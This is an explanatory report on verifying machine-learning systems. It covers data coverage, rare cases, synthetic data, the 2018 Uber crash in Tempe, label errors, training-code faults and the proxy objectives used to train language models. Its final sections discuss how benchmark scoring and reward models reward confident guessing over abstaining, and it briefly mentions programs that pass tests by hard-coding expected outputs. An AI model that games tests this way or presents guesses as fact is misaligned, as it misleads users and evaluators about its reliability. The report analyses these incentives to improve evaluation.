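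Their 1.97 million rows of simulated data filled only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62%. In the table of 192,000 cells, the same rows had filled 6,455, averaging about 300 rows per cell, but more than two-thirds of those 6,455 cells turned out to be irrelevant. Low coverage was to be expected because the simulations had been made for other purposes. The list of 74,415 empty cells is useful because engineers can turn them into new scenarios.

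Filling every cell would still not prove the system safe. One data point is enough to fill a cell, and Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient. Most of the reduction came from fixing or ignoring two variables, not from the physics of the encounter, so the reduced table cannot reveal a lack of data on encounters with a climbing aircraft.

Counting filled cells says nothing about proportions either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for data that are representative as well as complete, meaning that they follow the intended distribution. In a companion paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

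$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of the data that condition *x* should have, and *Q*(*x*) is the share it does have. If a car will do 30% of its driving at night but only 12% of the scenes are at night, the divergence is about 0.11. On the researchers' suggested scale, anything from 0.05 to 0.15 is good, so this dataset counts as good even though it has less than half the night scenes it should have.

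The measure changes little when rare conditions are missing. The researchers assign an empty range a nominal share of one in a million, so the absence of a condition that should make up 1 in 100,000 scenes adds only about 0.00002 to the divergence. A low divergence is therefore no evidence that the data include rare cases, and engineers still need to look for empty cells.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

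If a condition appears in a fraction *p* of scenes, the probability that *n* independent scenes contain no example of it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a condition appears in 1 of 100,000 scenes, a dataset of 50,000 scenes has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. A 95% chance of at least one example requires about 300,000 scenes, which would contain an average of three examples.

An operating domain contains many rare conditions. If there are 100 of them, and each appears in one of every 100,000 scenes, a dataset of 300,000 scenes will miss five on average. Engineers also need more than one example of each condition. To have a 95% chance of collecting at least 100 examples of a single condition, they need about 11.7 million scenes. These figures assume that the scenes are independent, so a fleet that drives the same streets every day would need to collect more scenes.

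A network seldom learns to handle a rare case from one example. Standard loss functions weight every example equally, as Abrecht and colleagues note, so the network may get a single rare scene wrong with almost no increase in its total loss. A large network may instead memorise the scene, which lowers the training loss without producing a rule that works for other wheelchairs, angles or lighting. A single image also cannot show which of its details matter, so the network may respond to a poster in the background.

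Engineers can repeat a single image a hundred times or increase its weight, which gives it more influence on training but adds no variety. Abrecht and colleagues recognise such weighting as a way to account for the severity of an error, and warn that adding data on under-represented cases may affect performance on others. Engineers who find a single example therefore usually have reason to collect more like it.

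### Filling the gaps

The most direct remedy is to film the missing condition. This produces real images of it, but it is expensive, and filming in dangerous weather puts people at risk. Staged scenes also tend to resemble one another. Abrecht and colleagues favour recording in varied real situations rather than on test tracks, because real recordings also capture details that nobody thought to specify.

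A company with cars on the road can search its recordings instead. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, an automated search cut 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles. The search spared people from reviewing the other 99.9% of the recordings, but it can find only situations that the fleet has recorded and the search software recognises. If it relies on a detector that misses wheelchair users, it will probably miss them too. The figures measure how rare the situations are, but they don't measure how much a network improves after training on them.

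Engineers can simulate a dangerous scene as often as they like, but clips that look varied may reuse a small set of parts. The simulated driving dataset in *Cosmos 3* includes rare events such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on unusual paths, but it uses only 8 pedestrian models and 3 pedestrian animations. These allow at most 24 combinations of model and animation, however many clips the simulator produces.

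Augmentation alters real images, for instance by darkening them or adding fog, and usually keeps their labels. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a network that turns clear-weather photographs into bad-weather ones. Researchers trained a second network on clear images and these synthetic ones to identify what each part of an image shows. On real bad-weather images, the average overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones was 78.57%, which rivals the best methods, although its training included no real bad-weather images. This is good evidence that augmentation can help with changes in appearance, but adding fog does not supply objects missing from the original photographs, such as wheelchairs.

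Generative models can add missing objects to the training data. *M4World* (2026) used a few clips of a rare truck hauling a tree to adapt a model that generates driving video. Adding 500 synthetic clips to 50,000 real ones substantially raised the proportion of such trucks that a detector found and had little effect on ordinary detection. The result covers only one object, which people had already identified as a problem. In *One Image is All You Need* (2026), detectors trained only on the paper's synthetic images remained competitive with detectors trained on real ones.

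Such comparisons can mislead if one network trains for longer. Many earlier studies trained a network on synthetic data and then on real data, and compared it with one that had only the second round of training. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports that the benefit of the synthetic data became negligible when the network trained only on real data made twice as many passes through the data. The paper's own method still improved detection when both networks had the same amount of training, with synthetic images making up less than 2% of the data. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) also reports gains from adding synthetic data to a large real dataset, especially in difficult conditions.

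Synthetic data can also introduce errors. A generator trained on few images of wheelchairs may draw wheels that merge into the road, and a detector trained on its output may learn to identify wheelchairs by that flaw. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that unfiltered synthetic data can introduce visual flaws, make a network's stated confidence less reliable and bias the software that plans the car's path. A generator set to produce dangerous scenes may produce implausible ones, so better results on synthetic tests may not mean lower risk on the road.

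Large-scale pretraining means training a network on a huge, general dataset before adapting it to the task. In principle, this reduces the number of rare examples needed, because the network has already learned about wheels, seated people and darkness. There is little evidence that it solves the problem. *M4World* notes that thousands of hours of new driving data each day keep improving large perception models on common cases, but the models still struggle with rare ones.

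Large driving models also have trouble with rare events. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tested two versions of one such model, Alpamayo, on simulated rare events chosen for their difficulty. Without additional training on such events, the two versions collided in 58.8% and 61.1% of them on average. Collision rates such as 33.3% and 100% in individual categories suggest that each category contained few events, so the small difference between the versions means little.

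A sensible plan is to search existing recordings first, film the conditions missing from them, and generate synthetic examples of conditions too rare or dangerous to film. Engineers should keep some real examples of each condition out of training, because they need them to test whether the synthetic examples helped.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber's test vehicle in Tempe killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced her death to a chain of causes, so missing training data alone does not explain it.

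On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along North Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit, before it crashed. One operator was in the driver's seat, and the road was dry and lit. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists night among the conditions in which Uber allowed the system to operate, so the crash happened inside the operating domain.

The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. After that, the system relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to classify her.

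| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
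| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. She was walking across the road throughout, but each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

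The software also had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Because its classification of her kept changing, it had no way to predict her path.

The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. At both the start and the end of that second, preventing the crash required harder braking than the design permitted. The design did not allow hard braking merely to soften a crash, so the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

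Uber relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

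The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the video of them working. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

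Most of these failures came from programmers' choices rather than gaps in data. Programmers had chosen to discard the motion history, delay the braking and leave crossings away from crosswalks out of the possible goals for pedestrians. The last choice left a gap in the specification, although people at Uber knew about the hazard. The company trained its operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, and operators reported meeting them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but more driving could not correct rules already in the software.

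The misclassification is the only event in the sequence that missing data might explain. NTSB's account of the perception system does not describe the training data or identify the type of model that classified the pedestrian. In one place it attributes the error to the absence of a crosswalk, and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects. So the published findings do not establish that a deep network was responsible, or that more images of people pushing bicycles would have prevented the error.

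After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to consider that pedestrians might cross away from crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The new version both classified her correctly and predicted her path, so the simulation does not show which change would have been enough to save her.

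## Checking labels, data processing and training code

A network can be defective even when its training dataset covers every condition in the operating domain. Annotators may have given images the wrong labels, a program may have corrupted the images before training, or the training code may contain a mistake. Developers could in principle find all of these errors by inspection, but many go unnoticed because a network trained with them still runs and often scores well.

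### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 images of pedestrians, 900 walking and 100 in wheelchairs, and 100 of the 1,000 images are wrongly labelled "no pedestrian". How much harm these errors do depends on which images are mislabelled.

If a group of images look alike to the network, it gives them all about the same probability *q* of showing a pedestrian. When a fraction *r* of the group has the label "pedestrian", the average logarithmic loss is

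$$L(q) = -r\ln q - (1-r)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at *q* = *r*. Training therefore pushes the output for each group towards the proportion of its labels that say "pedestrian".

| How the 100 errors arose | Wrong labels, walking | Wrong labels, wheelchair | Output, walking | Output, wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators slipped at random | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Annotators marked only people on foot | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

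If the system reports a pedestrian whenever the output exceeds 0.5, the first network detects everybody, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones in both groups. The second network never detects a wheelchair user, although its training set has the same number of wrong labels.

Random labelling errors cancel out only when there are enough similar examples. If a rare case has three images and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two labels are wrong. A large network may also memorise individual wrong labels.

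Asking several people to label each image helps with random errors. If five annotators each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of cases. Majority voting does not fix systematic biases, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues note in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). If all five annotators follow an instruction to mark people on foot, they will all leave out wheelchair users.

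The same annotators usually label both the training data and the held-out test set, so the test set repeats their systematic errors. If they left wheelchair users unlabelled, a network that misses every wheelchair user could still get a perfect score.

### What audits of test sets have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reported the first broad audit of labels, covering ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and the researchers had five people review each flagged example they checked. The reviewers judged 51% of these labels wrong, averaged over the datasets. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they confirmed 2,916 wrong labels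 out of 50,000, or about 6%. This is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

Volkov and colleagues later relabelled all 50,000 images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none from any class. The estimated error rate depends on who does the relabelling. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) calculates a rate of 11.1% from the new labels and 15.7% from an earlier relabelling. The two relabellings agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right.

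The main problem in driving data is unlabelled objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled two collections of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two general image collections. In the images they reviewed, the original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. Part of the difference comes from labelling conventions, because KITTI's makers deliberately left some regions of the images unlabelled. Most of the omitted objects are small. If we count only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the omissions equal 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

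Small objects are often distant, so these omissions are systematic, and they appear to affect what detectors learn. Three detectors trained on the original KITTI labels scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 when tested against the same kind of labels, but about 27 when tested against the new ones. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the detectors had adapted to the original labelling. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet. On mislabelled images, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and gave the correct answer less often.

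The answer keys in language model benchmarks are labels too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes keys that treat growth or depreciation at a constant percentage rate as linear. By that reasoning, a car bought for $10,000 that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $8,000 after two years, but the correct value is $8,100. A model trained on such keys would repeat the mistake in similar problems.

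*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, had many faulty items. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had repeatedly failed. After the corrections, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the corrected set kept only 116 of the 202 questions. In another physics test, the grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

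Label errors often leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that removing 125 disputed questions from a medical test raised each of the twelve models' scores by two to three percentage points and changed their order only by separating two that had been tied. A few wrong labels may therefore be tolerable when choosing between models.

A safety requirement, by contrast, sets an absolute level. Suppose a detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and engineers test it on a million labelled pedestrians. If 1,000 of the labels actually mark posters or shadows, a perfect detector appears to miss 1,000 people, 100 times the limit. People can find these errors by rechecking the cases where the detector and the labels disagree, but this will not reveal pedestrians whom both the annotators and the detector overlooked.

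### Faults in data processing and training code

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) gathered 86 reproducible real faults and sorted them using the catalogue of human mistakes mentioned at the start, the taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues (2020). The table gives the most common types, with an invented example of each.

| Type of fault | Number | Example |
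|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | 34 | The steps are so small that training ends before the network has learned much |
| Activation function | 33 | The last layer can only output 1 |
| Loss function | 20 | A yes-or-no task uses squared error |
| Quality of the training data | 20 | Records have wrong labels or missing values |
| Missing preprocessing | 12 | Inputs have very different scales |

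Many faults belong to several types, so the full list of counts adds up to more than 86. The counts don't show how common each type is in industry, because the researchers excluded faults that crashed the program and took 19 of the 86 from a collection devoted to data errors.

An activation function is a simple non-linear function that a network applies to the results of each layer. Without one, two layers with weight matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ compute *W*₂(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*x*, which a single layer could do. Choosing the wrong function for the last layer can be worse. Softmax turns a list of outputs into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. If a programmer applies it to the single output *z* of a pedestrian detector, the result is *e*ᶻ/*e*ᶻ = 1 for every image. The network then reports a pedestrian in every image, and its accuracy is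 90% if 90% of the test images contain one.

A wrong loss function can make training ignore the worst mistakes. Suppose that the network gives a real pedestrian a probability *q* of 0.001. The size of the correction depends on how steeply the loss changes with *z*, the number that the network converts into that probability. For the logarithmic loss the slope is *q* − 1, or about −1. For the squared error it is

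$$2(q-1)\,q\,(1-q) \approx -0.002$$

so the correction is 500 times weaker, although the network could hardly be more wrong.

Missing normalisation can leave a model's inputs on very different scales. If a model with one weight predicts *wx* and trains on the squared error with step size η, each training step multiplies the error in *w* by 1 − 2η*x*². When *x* is an income of 50,000, the error grows unless η is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a step size that small, each step removes only about a millionth of the error in the weight for an age of 40. A model that uses both inputs will learn from income and practically ignore age, unless the engineers rescale them.

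Preprocessing can also differ between training and use. The training program may divide pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, while the program in the car gives the model the raw values from 0 to 255. The two programs may also store colours in different orders, one as red, green, blue and the other in reverse. Both programs look correct when a reviewer reads them separately, and a held-out test that uses the training program's preprocessing will not reveal the difference.

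These mistakes may not cause a crash, because software libraries mostly check the shape and type of arrays rather than their values. Training may also partly compensate for a fault by adjusting the weights. An engineer who sees an accuracy of 91% cannot know that correct code would have reached 94%. Repeated training runs give slightly different results even without a fault, so Ahmed and colleagues trained every version five times.

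### Checking the labels

The first check is to have people relabel a sample and measure how often they agree with one another and with the existing labels. Simple agreement can mislead when a class is rare. If two annotators each mark a pedestrian in 2% of images, they will agree on about 96% of the images even if they place their marks at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

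where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 98% gives a kappa of only 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Engineers should sample each important slice of the data separately. If 10 images in 100,000 show a wheelchair user, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them.

Annotators should also work without seeing the existing label, because it can bias their answers. Penquitt and colleagues compared the answers of people who saw a suggested class with those of people who did not. For kitchen objects in one general dataset, the suggestion raised the average share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points. It had no such effect in KITTI, a driving dataset, so the bias varies with the data.

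Relabelling also tests the labelling instructions. Volkov and colleagues had assumed they could write reliable guidelines in advance, but their trained annotators kept encountering new questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The researchers repeatedly revised the guidelines and began a second pass over images already labelled. High agreement between annotators does not show that the instructions are right. If the instructions say to mark only people on foot, annotators can agree perfectly and still leave out other people the system must detect, so somebody has to compare the instructions with the safety requirements.

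Relabelling everything is expensive, so the next check uses trained models to choose which examples people review first. Guo tested 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Ranking the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label worked almost as well. But the 1,892 images accounted for only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

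The results are weaker for objects in street scenes. Penquitt and colleagues listed the objects that a detector reported but the labels lacked, sorted by the detector's confidence. At the best cut-off for KITTI, 57% of the listed objects were real label errors, and the list contained 62% of all such errors. For Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. Three specialised methods did worse on both datasets, although earlier studies had reported good results for such methods on artificial label errors.

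A model that has learned a systematic error from its training labels predicts the same wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels to find mistakes works better with a model trained on other data. People also need to review each flagged example before deleting it, because rare and difficult cases are hard for a program to distinguish from label errors. Deleting these cases automatically would recreate the gaps in the data that the data collection was meant to fill.

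### Checking incoming data

Many systems retrain on data that arrive every day, so a one-off audit is not enough. A validation program can reject records with missing fields or impossible values, such as a negative age, and raise an alarm when the number of records or the frequency of a label changes sharply. It should check each supplier's data separately. Suppose one games company supplies a tenth of the records, and the share of its players who make a purchase appears to double from 2% to 4%. If the share stays at 2% for the other suppliers, the overall share rises only to 2.2%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

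Engineers can find preprocessing mismatches by sending the same raw input through the training program and the deployed program and comparing the numbers that reach the network. When they use somebody else's network, they can compare the accuracy they measure with the published figure. Guo did this for 31 models and found every result within half a percentage point of the published one. This comparison could still miss a mismatch that affects only a few kinds of image.

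Unity, which makes software for building video games, lost revenue in 2022 partly because of bad training data. Its advertising tool Audience Pinpointer estimates how valuable a player will be to an advertiser and sets a bid for that player. In *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), Unity's managers told investors that a fault in the platform had made the tool less accurate, and that the company had lost the value of part of its training data, due in part to "ingesting bad data from a large customer".

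Unity estimated the impact in 2022 at about $110 million, with roughly $66 million in the second quarter, $33 million in the third and $11 million in the fourth. The total includes the effects of recovery time and delays to other products, so the share caused by the customer's data is unknown. Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain and improve the model, and then wait for advertisers to increase their spending again. It also began installing systems to monitor data, raise alarms and recover from such problems.

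On the call with analysts, Unity (2022) said that this customer's data had not caused the whole impact and that several incidents had affected the training data. When an analyst asked whether the platform fault was a software bug or a data problem, an executive called it a combination of different things. Unity did not describe what was wrong with the data, so outsiders cannot tell which check would have found the problem. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, shareholders sued, alleging that Unity had concealed deficiencies that made its machine learning less accurate. The court dismissed the suit and entered final judgment in April 2025.

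The public record does not show that Audience Pinpointer was a deep network. Unity's documentation calls it a machine-learning model, a term that also covers simpler methods such as decision trees. *Unity's AI Ad Platform Is Out Of Beta After A Complete Rebuild*, an AdExchanger article about the tool's successor, is no more specific. The loss is still good evidence of what bad training data can cost a business, because any model that learns from data is exposed to the same problem.

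### Checking the training code

Engineers can quickly check the code by training the network on a very small batch, perhaps ten examples, until it has memorised them. They switch off anything meant to prevent memorising, and the training loss should fall almost to zero. If it does not, the code or the settings are probably at fault. The network whose only output is always 1 would fail this check at once on a batch that included images without pedestrians. Engineers can also check the loss before training starts. An untrained network that chooses between ten classes should give each a probability of about 0.1, which makes the loss about 2.3. A much higher loss suggests badly scaled inputs or weights.

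This check takes minutes, but it finds only faults that prevent learning. A network can memorise ten wrong labels as easily as ten correct ones, and it can memorise images with reversed colours. It will also minimise an objective that is coded correctly but rewards the wrong thing.

The last check is on the tests themselves. In seeded-fault testing, also called mutation testing, engineers deliberately introduce a fault, retrain the network and see whether their tests detect it. DeepCrime, a tool De Vita and colleagues used in the clustering experiment described earlier, can introduce 24 types of fault, including changing some of the labels, deleting training data, lowering the learning rate and removing an activation function. If engineers relabel every wheelchair user as background and the retrained network still passes, the tests contain too few wheelchair users.

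A passed test is more informative if seeded faults behave like real ones. Ahmed and colleagues compared the two, using the 86 real faults, by checking which test inputs exposed each fault. An input exposes a fault if the correct network gets it right and the faulty network gets it wrong. Suppose 100 inputs expose a seeded fault, 300 expose a real fault, and 60 expose both. The coupling strength is the share of the seeded fault's inputs that also expose the real one, here 60/100 = 0.6. The similarity is the number of shared inputs divided by the number that expose at least one of the faults, here 60/340, or about 0.18. Because training is partly random, the study replaced these counts with probabilities from five training runs.

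Its results were close to this example. For most types of fault seeded before training, the median coupling strength was above 0.5, and the highest was about 0.6. The median similarity was only 0.15 to 0.25. Earlier studies found that altering the weights of a trained network instead was 60 to 150 times faster. But faults seeded before training were more realistic. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest median similarity for 64.

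Seeded faults are therefore more useful for exposing weak tests than for confirming that tests are good. Tests that miss a seeded fault need more or better examples, but tests that detect every seeded fault may still miss a real one that affects different inputs. Seeded faults resembled real faults least when they were in the training data, where similarity stayed below 0.4, so seeding is a poor substitute for checking labels and incoming data directly.

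## Checking what the training objective rewards

Training can produce a defective system even when the code and data are free of mistakes, because the quantity it optimises is only a proxy for what people want. Suppose engineers train a car's driving software by trial and error in a simulator. They subtract 1 point each time the car brakes hard, which passengers dislike, and 1,000 points for each collision. The sensors pick up something that might be a person. If *q* is the probability that driving on causes a collision, and braking would prevent it, driving on loses 1,000*q* points on average and braking loses 1. The software therefore learns to brake only when *q* exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the safety requirement allows a risk of only 1 in 100,000, the engineers should have subtracted 100,000 points for a collision. The score rises steadily during training even though this penalty is wrong.

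A collision is easy to recognise, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question. Developers of language models, which are networks that produce text, therefore have to rely on much rougher substitutes.

### How developers train language models

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the network reads a huge collection of text and predicts each next token, a word or part of a word. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

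$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. This objective rewards resemblance to the training text, whether or not the text is true. If many writers repeat a misconception, the network lowers its loss by repeating it too.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of good responses written by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT and lists some of the qualities its ratings are meant to measure, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

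Some ratings come from automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a number with an answer key, and others come from people. Since people cannot rate every response, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. Both kinds of rating can be wrong. A program can pass its tests because it has the expected outputs written into it, and a person can prefer an answer because it sounds confident.

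### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher average score unless *p* is zero.

A model is tested on 1,000 questions and scores one point for each correct answer, with no penalty for wrong ones. It knows the answers to 600 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 600 if it abstains on the 400 it does not know, and 640 on average if it guesses, but guessing also produces an average of 360 false answers. Training on this score, or using it to choose between models, therefore favours a model that gives false answers over one that abstains.

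A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering pays only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence *t*, set *t* = *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9 points. With a 3-point penalty, the model that guesses scores 640 − 3 × 360 = −440, while the one that abstains still scores 600.

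Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose this penalty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as a remedy for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models present as fact. (Their paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold.) They argue that pretraining produces hallucinations and that the way tests are usually scored makes them persist.

Their analysis of pretraining assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. They use the model to sort a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half erroneous, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

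$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model produces an erroneous statement, and err_sort is the proportion of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. So a model that cannot tell valid statements from erroneous ones will also produce erroneous ones.

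Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday is not in the text, according to a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the text will produce dates for these people too, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

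Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but benchmark scoring discourages this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that adding hallucination tests will help while models lose points on all the main tests for abstaining. They want the main tests to penalise wrong answers and to state in their instructions how confident a model should be before it answers.

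*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, which would mean developers can manage the problem but not remove it. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program never hallucinates if it uses a database of answers and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The two sides seem to differ mainly on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

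A more practical objection is that better scoring of public benchmarks would not change a reward model trained on human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, so a reward model trained on their choices can rate a confident fabrication above an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues also argue from incentives, without training otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules, so the share of hallucinations caused by benchmarks is unknown.

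### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a factual test from an independent company that compares AI models. It has 3,000 questions, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that models must answer from memory, without search tools. The company defines the hallucination rate as

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

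In autumn 2026 this rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models. The figures for three of the models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the company's current standings. The values marked "about" are calculated from the company's published net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

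| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 11% | about 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | about 57% | about 12 | 67 |

"Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the highest rate, 59%, for GPT-6.2 Astra and a rate of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

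Fable's 57% rate covers only the questions it did not get right, and it got most questions right. Of all the answers it gave, about 13% were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a false answer. The net score uses a penalty of 1 point, and by that measure Fable leads and Argon comes last of the four. With a penalty of 9 points, which is suitable when a model should answer only if it is at least 90% confident, Argon would lead with about 29 points and Fable would have about −29. A model might abstain more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want them to do so.

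The rate can vary greatly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, although accuracy rose only modestly. How often a model guesses therefore doesn't depend only on how much it knows, though we can't tell from these figures what OpenAI changed. Some scoring has also changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the company's overall index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model that guesses would earn 6.4 of these 15 points and the one that abstains would earn 11.

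Developers' own hallucination rates can differ widely from those measured by others. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same day, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis used different tests, so neither result refutes the other. A safety requirement that limits a language model's hallucination rate therefore has to specify the test questions and the denominator used to calculate the rate.

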